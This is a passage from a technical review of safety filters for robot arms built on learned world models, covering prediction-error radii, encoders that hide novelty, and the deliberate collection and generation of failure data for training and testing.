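The radius $q_{t+1}$ is a quantile of the errors so far. In the arm experiments, the aim is for 20% of errors to exceed the radius, so it starts at the 80th percentile. Each error larger than the radius raises that percentile by four points, and each smaller one lowers it by one. Five large errors in a row would therefore bring the radius to its cap, $q_{\max}$, which comes from held-out trajectories. The filter also uses the cap at the start of a run, before it has recorded enough errors.

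In the slippery zone, the observed error rose sharply, the value fell, and the new filter steered the car away in time. The researchers then simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures, and its success rate was similar to the others'. The researchers also disturbed the model by changing the length of its time steps or delaying the images. Under these disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it classed so many situations as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled. The new filter had the highest success rate.

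On hardware, the arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The 480 runs replayed recorded throws, half of them failures, under three conditions. Under normal conditions, all the filters rescued many failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many, while the other two largely failed. When the images were delayed by ten frames, or two thirds of a second, the best alternative rescued only half as many throws as the new filter. Old images look normal, so the networks did not flag them as unfamiliar. The worst-case search took about 40 milliseconds per step, which was fast enough for 15 decisions per second, while UNISafe took 17 milliseconds.

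Their theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, the limit over $T$ steps is

$$0.3 + \frac{17}{T}$$

and it holds with a probability of at least 95% for trajectories like the calibration ones. Over 100 steps, the error could exceed the radius in up to 47% of them. For runs shorter than 25 steps, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The theorem also does not prevent the large errors from occurring exactly when the robot is in danger.

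More basically, the filter can respond to an error only after observing it. Suppose the base of the tall load has worn down, so that gravity increases the tilt by half in each step instead of by a third. The arm can now save the load only up to a tilt of 0.6, but the value function still puts the limit at 0.9. While the tilt stays around 0.1, the predictions are off by about 0.02, and the radius settles near 0.02. Then a bump tips the load to 0.5. Adding one large error to many small ones hardly changes their quantile, so the radius stays near 0.02.

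The planner now proposes a swing that adds 0.1. The predicted tilt is 0.77, and the worst case within the radius is 0.79, so the filter allows the swing. The real tilt becomes 0.85, and the load falls two steps later. The filter can't use the prediction error to reject the swing, because the error appears only after the step that made the fall unavoidable. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee.

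Alrasheed and colleagues describe the same delay for wrong latent predictions in general. Their detector, MEND, is designed to avoid it by learning from real transitions which latents can follow the current one, so it can check a prediction before the outcome is observed. Its highest AUROC on two navigation tasks was 0.80.

Observed errors also cannot replace recorded violations. The training data contained 1,286 failures among 3,000 trajectories for the vase task and 150 among 500 for the tomato task. A value function trained only on safe data may be positive everywhere, in which case its lowest value within any radius is also positive. UNISafe can at least treat unfamiliar transitions as failures when the data contain no recorded failures.

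### When the encoder hides the novelty

All these methods need the encoder to capture what is new about a situation. If the latent holds only x and y, a falling load does not change it. The networks' predictions still agree, so UNISafe's uncertainty stays low, and the predicted latent still matches the observed one, so Cao and Bansal's error stays low too. The warning signals that Hansen and Wang compute from their world model's outputs would miss the falling load for the same reason.

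The matched scenes of Mootz and colleagues suggest that this could happen with a real encoder. Their frozen world model encodes the two scenes in each pair as nearly identical latents, so an ensemble trained on those latents would almost certainly give both scenes the same uncertainty, though they did not test an ensemble.

The encoder that levels off at 0.3 is a less extreme case. If the robot does nothing for one step at a tilt of 0.85, the load falls. But the networks receive a latent tilt of 0.3 and an ordinary command, a combination that occurs in the log, so they probably all predict a harmless outcome. The log also contains some near-boundary transitions with the same latent but different outcomes. But if each network accounts for them by widening its predicted distribution, the Jensen–Rényi divergence subtracts that spread as noise.

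Observed errors would be unusually large in this case. If the arm applies a full correction at 0.85, the model predicts a tilt of 0.1, while the encoder still outputs 0.3 for the next image. The error is 0.2, ten times what it was with the worn base during normal driving. Yet the worst latent within 0.2 of the prediction is a tilt of 0.3, which the value function rates as safe, so the filter still would not intervene. Engineers could use the error as an alarm and stop the robot whenever it stays high. But they would have to set the alarm's threshold on the same log, and the load would already be leaning at 0.83 by the time the error appeared.

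## What does deliberately sampling violations add?

Deliberate violation sampling means collecting or generating violating and near-boundary transitions on purpose, for training or for testing. For example, engineers can make the load fall and record what happens, instead of inferring that a state is dangerous because it is unfamiliar. They can stage failures on the real robot, disturb the controls in a simulator, run partly trained policies or have a model generate failures, and each method reaches different states.

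### Four sources of violations

Staging failures on hardware records real physics, but only in states the engineers are willing to set up. *WorldLine* (2026), which presents a learned video simulator for robot arms, used controlled runs that ended in missed grasps, slipping objects, collisions or unfinished tasks. For the tall load, engineers could tip a dummy of the same shape and weight onto mats. Every fall takes an operator's time and may damage the arm. Precautions can also spoil the data. A rope that stops the dummy before a tilt of 1 keeps the fall out of the recording and adds a force that is not among the robot's actions, as the technician's catch did.

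Once someone has built a simulator, simulating falls takes only computing time and endangers nothing. But simulated friction and contact may differ from real friction and contact. Zhao and colleagues report some transfer to real data. Their world model learned about failures only in simulation, yet its predictions also improved on real failure videos.

Random disturbances mostly produce violations far from the boundary. If the arm does nothing, a tilt of 0.6 grows to 0.8 and then to 1.07, so the fall contains only one near-boundary state and no examples of the arm straining to hold the load.

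Half-trained policies produce those struggles. Suppose a policy corrects by 0.28 per step when the arm could manage 0.3. A load at 0.86 then leans a little further each step and passes through eight near-boundary states before it falls. The first four are below 0.9, where a full correction would still save the load, and the last four are above it. Training produces half-trained policies anyway, so running them in a simulator takes little extra effort. On hardware they are riskier than staged failures, because nobody chooses when they fail. They also make only their own mistakes, so the data still lacks any hazard that the policy never approaches.

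A model can generate failures without further accidents, including in scenes where nobody has recorded one. This takes computing and review time. The danger is that a safety filter may later learn from generated outcomes that are wrong.

### Matched successes and failures in WorldGuide

*WorldGuide* draws failures from simulated disturbances and half-trained policies. The researchers moved objects from their expected positions, added noise to the controls and scripted mistakes such as closing the gripper before aligning it. They also ran checkpoints saved during policy training. They kept the failed episodes from both sources. This gave 5,610 failed trajectories for RoboTwin, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, alongside 6,600 successful ones.

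The world model is a JEPA with SIGReg, and it trains in two stages. In the first, it learns to predict the next latents on successes and failures together. In the second, the researchers pair each successful segment with a failed one from the same task. The failure must begin at about the same point in the task, and among the candidates they take the one whose features are closest. If $\hat z_i^+$ and $\hat z_i^-$ are the predicted latents of pair $i$, the second stage adds the loss

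$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\ m - d(\hat z_i^+, \hat z_i^-)\right)$$

Here $d$ is a weighted squared distance, and $m$ is 0.7. A pair adds to the loss only while its latents are closer than $m$, so training pushes apart two scenes that look alike but end differently. Neither next-latent prediction nor SIGReg does this directly.

The researchers then use the finished world model as a reward for training a robot policy, and discard the model after training. The table gives the policy's success rate in percent. LIBERO is a second set of simulated tasks.

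| Training of the world model | RoboTwin | RoboTwin, randomised scenes | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 80.1 | 80.2 | 96.5 |
| Successes only | 82.4 | 81.9 | 97.5 |
| Successes and failures | 83.0 | 83.5 | 97.8 |
| The same, then matched pairs | 85.7 | 86.1 | 98.4 |
| The same, then random pairs | 78.3 | 77.1 | 95.5 |

Adding failures to the first stage raised success on RoboTwin by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Training on matched pairs of a success and a failure added another 2.6 to 2.7 points. When the pairs were drawn at random from the same task, the policy did worse than with no world model. Random pairs also differ in layout and in how far the task has progressed, so the model can tell the success from the failure without learning anything about the failure. Random pairs taken from the same point in the task recovered most of the loss, reaching 84.7% and 84.2% success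 on RoboTwin.

The researchers also trained linear probes to tell 109 held-out failed episodes from 100 successful ones. Just before the failure, the second stage raised the probes' AUROC from 0.75 to 0.85. Early in the episode, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. Raw prediction error separated success from failure no better than chance, even in a latent trained on failures.

These results are stronger evidence for pairing than for any particular source of failures. The researchers did not test the two sources separately, so their claim that half-trained policies cover the boundary densely is plausible but untested. Most of the failures are harmless mistakes such as missed grasps. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 11 of 60 trials and each of two alternatives succeeded in 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

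### Moving a recorded failure into a new scene

In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) generate variations of real failures. Their two-armed robot picks up a reel of electronic parts, hands it to the other arm and places it on a stack. They had 80 recordings, of which 35 contained a missed pickup, a slip or a drop during the handover. They fine-tuned a large pretrained video model on 66 of the 80 recordings, including 29 failures.

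To make a new failure, they take the robot's motion from a failed recording and insert it into a successful one. The video model receives the first image of the successful scene and the altered motion, and generates the next 3.2 seconds. For example, a recording of the robot dropping one reel becomes a clip of it dropping a blue reel in a different arrangement. The outcome may differ from the original, so an automated pipeline labels what each clip contains and human reviewers check the labels.

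The researchers combined 27 failed recordings with two successful scenes each and generated two versions of every combination. Of the 108 clips, they selected 75 that contained a failure. The failure was the intended one in 69 of these and a different one in the other six.

They then trained a detector to recognise ongoing failures from video and tested it on a separate recording session with 36 failures and 41 clean runs. Average precision summarises how many alarms are correct across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

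| Training data for the detector | Failures detected | Average precision | Clean runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 25 of 36 | 0.04 | 41 of 41 |
| Real, one ordinary frame per failure frame | 21 of 36 | 0.31 | 4 of 41 |
| Real, five ordinary frames per failure frame | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

The generated clips helped, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The detector trained with them found five more failures than the better of the two detectors trained only on real data. Those two used the same recordings, yet one found seven more failures than the other, which is a larger gap. They differed in the number of ordinary frames and training updates, and the better one also gave failure frames five times the weight. Santhosh and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. They also corrected some test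 labels after looking at false alarms, though they scored every detector on the same final labels.

In a second experiment with two detector sizes and three other tasks, generated clips improved accuracy in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, the smaller detector's accuracy stayed at 58.5% on a task of placing a vial and a test tube in a rack.

The first experiment tests whether a detector can detect a failure in progress, and the second tests whether it can detect from a whole episode that the task failed. A latent safety filter must predict a failure from an earlier latent state, and Santhosh and colleagues did not test this.

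### Can a model generate a violation it has never seen?

FailureGen's video model had 29 real failures to learn from, but the tall-load log has no falls. Any falls generated by a model trained only on that log would depend on how the model extrapolates. If the log includes the technician's catch, and the model has learned from it that a load at 0.95 returns to upright, the model will generate more loads that return from 0.95. Training on these examples reinforces the error, and generating more of them would not help because they would all share it.

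Checking the model's output helps only partly. A reviewer who knows how loads fall can reject a clip in which a toppled load stands up again, but cannot select a correct fall if the model never generates one. PROCO's written rule can detect a predicted tilt above the limit, but whether the model predicts such a tilt depends on the learned dynamics. Testing a filter on generated falls is even less reliable, because the filter and the test may share the same mistake, which the test would then miss.

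Broad pretraining could break this circle by teaching the model about falls from other data. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for this in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*. They pretrained a video world model called Prophet on over 31 million sampled trajectories from several robot datasets, then fine-tuned it on only successful demonstrations from BRIDGE, a dataset of real robot-arm tasks. Prophet could still generate failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target or drifts away after contact, so fine-tuning only on successes evidently doesn't have to make a model predict success every time.

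It is unclear whether these failures are accurate, because the researchers show example images but do not compare them with what a real arm would have done. They also do not say that the pretraining data were free of failures. Prophet had probably seen real failures during pretraining, since one of the sources was DROID, which other researchers later filtered to keep only episodes marked successful.

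Prophet also learned to predict the effects of human intervention, which a safety filter should not learn. People who recorded demonstrations for another of its tasks, pulling a tissue from a box, sometimes adjusted the object by hand partway through, and Prophet sometimes predicts that the object will shift in the same way. The researchers regard this as a sign of fidelity to the data. With the tall load, the equivalent would be predicting a rescue by a technician who isn't there.

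The direct test is to run the same actions from the same starting state in the model and in reality, then count the failures that occur in only one of them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues ran identical actions in Prophet and in a simulator to train a network that judges success. Those paired runs could also show how many of the simulator's failures do not occur in Prophet.

Such a comparison should measure motion and timing rather than image quality. In the test on closing drawers, a competing model had a better peak signal-to-noise ratio than Prophet (22.93 dB against 21.96 dB), but its error in the movement of pixels was 39% larger. For the tall load, engineers could release a dummy at several tilts between 0.8 and 1 and check whether the model correctly predicts which releases end in a fall and at which step.

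Training policies inside Prophet raised success on a real robot by 25 to 30 percentage points on average. This shows that its predictions are useful overall, but a policy can improve even if the model predicts many failures incorrectly, as long as the model ranks good actions above bad ones often enough.

### Learning from a fall without imitating it

Recorded violations help a dynamics model but can harm a policy trained to imitate the same data. A dynamics model estimates what follows an action, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, so a recording of a hard push that topples the load improves its estimate without making the push more likely. The policy estimates which action to take, $p(a \mid s)$, so the same recording makes it more likely to push hard.

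*SAFER* contains an early demonstration, using tasks in which a simulated arm has to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. The researchers trained an earlier method, PARROT, which learns a distribution over useful actions (a behaviour prior) from which reinforcement learning then chooses. When they added unsafe actions from otherwise successful runs to PARROT's training data, the resulting policies touched the container more often and succeeded less often.

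Leaving out the unsafe actions did not solve the problem either. PARROT trained only on safe, successful runs still gave high probability to unsafe actions it had never seen. SAFER therefore uses both kinds of action but treats them differently. Apart from a regularising term, it maximises

$$\log p(a_{\text{safe}} \mid s, c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c)$$

where $c$ is a latent inferred from recent images and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise unsafe actions. Summed over six tasks of 50,000 training steps each, policies using SAFER averaged about 2,800 violations, compared with 10,500 for PARROT trained on safe data. A version with the latent $c$ but without the second term had about 18,500. The counts varied widely between runs, and in one task both SAFER and PARROT had almost none.

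A team can keep falls in the data for its world model and remove them when it trains a policy by imitation. *WorldGuide* does this by having its policy imitate only expert demonstrations. *WorldLine* includes failed runs without outcome labels in its simulator's training data. The simulator can learn what an action leads to without those labels, but they are needed to train a failure classifier or filter the data later.

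### Where to sample

The most informative samples lie on both sides of the line between recoverable and unrecoverable, which for the tall load is a tilt of 0.9. Which actions are safe depends on the current tilt. If the arm adds $a$ to a load at tilt $\theta$, the load stays recoverable when

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\theta + a \leq 0.9$$

At a tilt of 0.6, a push of 0.05 leads to a tilt of 0.85 and a push of 0.15 leads to 0.95. These two pushes make a good matched pair because the starting images are the same, the next ones look nearly the same, and the load has not fallen in either, but the arm can prevent a fall only at 0.85. To label the pair correctly, engineers have to keep recording while the arm corrects as hard as it can. If it corrects less, the load could fall from 0.85, and they would wrongly label that tilt unrecoverable.

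Engineers would not know the 0.9 limit in advance, but they could find it with few falls. Suppose they know that the arm can save the dummy at 0.5 but not at 1, and they always try the midpoint of the remaining range. The dummy recovers at 0.75 and 0.875, falls at 0.938 and 0.906, and recovers at 0.891 and 0.898. After six trials, including two falls, they know the limit is between 0.898 and 0.906. This works when there is a single measurable variable and the behaviour is repeatable. If the limit also depends on the weight of the load and the slope of the floor, they have to search combinations of these variables.

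Choosing new trajectories by the model's uncertainty, as in curiosity-driven collection, does not guarantee samples of constraint violations. If the encoder's output levels off for violating states, it may encode them much like states already in the training data, leaving the model's uncertainty low.

Many annotations mark when something visibly goes wrong, which can be too late. WorldGuide uses a vision-language model to identify the earliest moment at which an operation fails. For the tall load, this method would probably mark the fall, several steps after the arm lost control. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* recommends recording the situation before a failure, its onset and cause, and any attempted recovery with its result. With these records, engineers could label the last recoverable state as well as the first visible failure.

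### Correcting the estimated risk

A dataset with many staged falls overstates how often falls happen. Suppose near-boundary states make up 10% of the new data and 40% of them lead to a fall. A naive count gives a risk of 4% per step. In normal operation, near-boundary states make up 0.05% of steps, so the risk would be 0.02% if the tilts and actions in those states were the same. To correct for this, engineers weight each sample by its frequency in normal operation divided by its frequency in the staged data, a density ratio like the one in the bound on held-out error. In this example, a near-boundary sample gets a weight of 0.05/10, or 0.005.

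If a push never appears in the log, its estimated frequency in normal operation is zero, so it adds nothing to the corrected risk, no matter how many times the engineers staged it. The engineers can learn from staged data that such a push topples the load, but not how often a new planner will make one.

Selecting samples by their outcome causes a different distortion. Suppose the same push at the same tilt topples the load one time in ten, depending on vibrations that the robot cannot sense. If engineers repeat it 1,000 times and keep every recording, a model can learn the correct 10%. If they keep the 100 falls and only 100 of the 900 other runs, it learns 50%. When a dataset includes falls $k$ times as often as other outcomes, the learned odds are $k$ times too high:

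$$\frac{r_{\text{learned}}}{1 - r_{\text{learned}}} = k\,\frac{r_{\text{true}}}{1 - r_{\text{true}}}$$

With $k$ = 9, dividing the learned odds of 1 by 9 gives odds of 1/9, which is the true risk of 10%. WorldGuide keeps only the failed episodes from its half-trained policies. This is harmless for separating matched pairs, but it would mislead anyone who estimated the probability of failure from the data.

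The same weights can undo the benefit of oversampling if engineers apply them to the encoder's training. Adding 10,000 staged transitions with an average squared tilt of 0.8 raises the penalty for dropping the tilt from 0.01 to about 0.08. Weighting those transitions back to their natural frequency returns the penalty to about 0.01, so training again does little to make the encoder keep the tilt. It is usually better to train the encoder and predictor on the oversampled data and correct only the probabilities.

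### One kind of violation need not help with another

A model can't learn how the load slides off its base from a thousand falls caused by hard pushes. Failures depend on different variables and physics, and the survey lists causes including misjudged positions, slipping objects, excessive force and poor planning. Zhao and colleagues compared training on different kinds of interaction and found that their model learned how objects respond from failed contact, and learned that a grasped object stays in the gripper from successful holding. A model therefore also needs ordinary successes near the boundary, or it may predict that every firm grasp slips.

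An encoder can fail to represent something important even when its data contains many violations of the right kind. The frozen encoder of Mootz and colleagues did not retain the movable block, although its log contained about 30,000 hazards. Each kind of violation therefore needs to be tested separately, even when the total count is large.

### Keeping some violations for testing

Engineers need to hold some violations out of training, even though violations are scarce, so that they can measure how many the filter misses. The data should be split by original recording, with any generated clips kept on the same side of the split as their source. Santhosh and colleagues made up to four clips from each failed recording, but they used only training recordings for this and tested on a separate session. WorldLine's researchers kept their evaluation scenes out of training and did not use DROID even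 to choose between versions of the model.

FailureGen's 75 clips come from only 23 failed recordings. Because clips from the same recording are related, they would also count as fewer than 75 of the 300 near-boundary samples needed for a 1% limit.

The test should include kinds of violations that are absent from the training data. Santhosh and colleagues left out one recording in which the robot dropped the reel during transport, because it did not fit their categories of failure. Leaving it out makes the scores easier to interpret, but it was the one case that could have hinted at how the detector handles a new kind of failure. For the tall load, engineers could train on falls caused by pushes and reserve falls caused by driving over a doorstep for the test. If the filter misses those, the engineers will want to add them to the training data, and they will then need another kind of fall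 for the next test.
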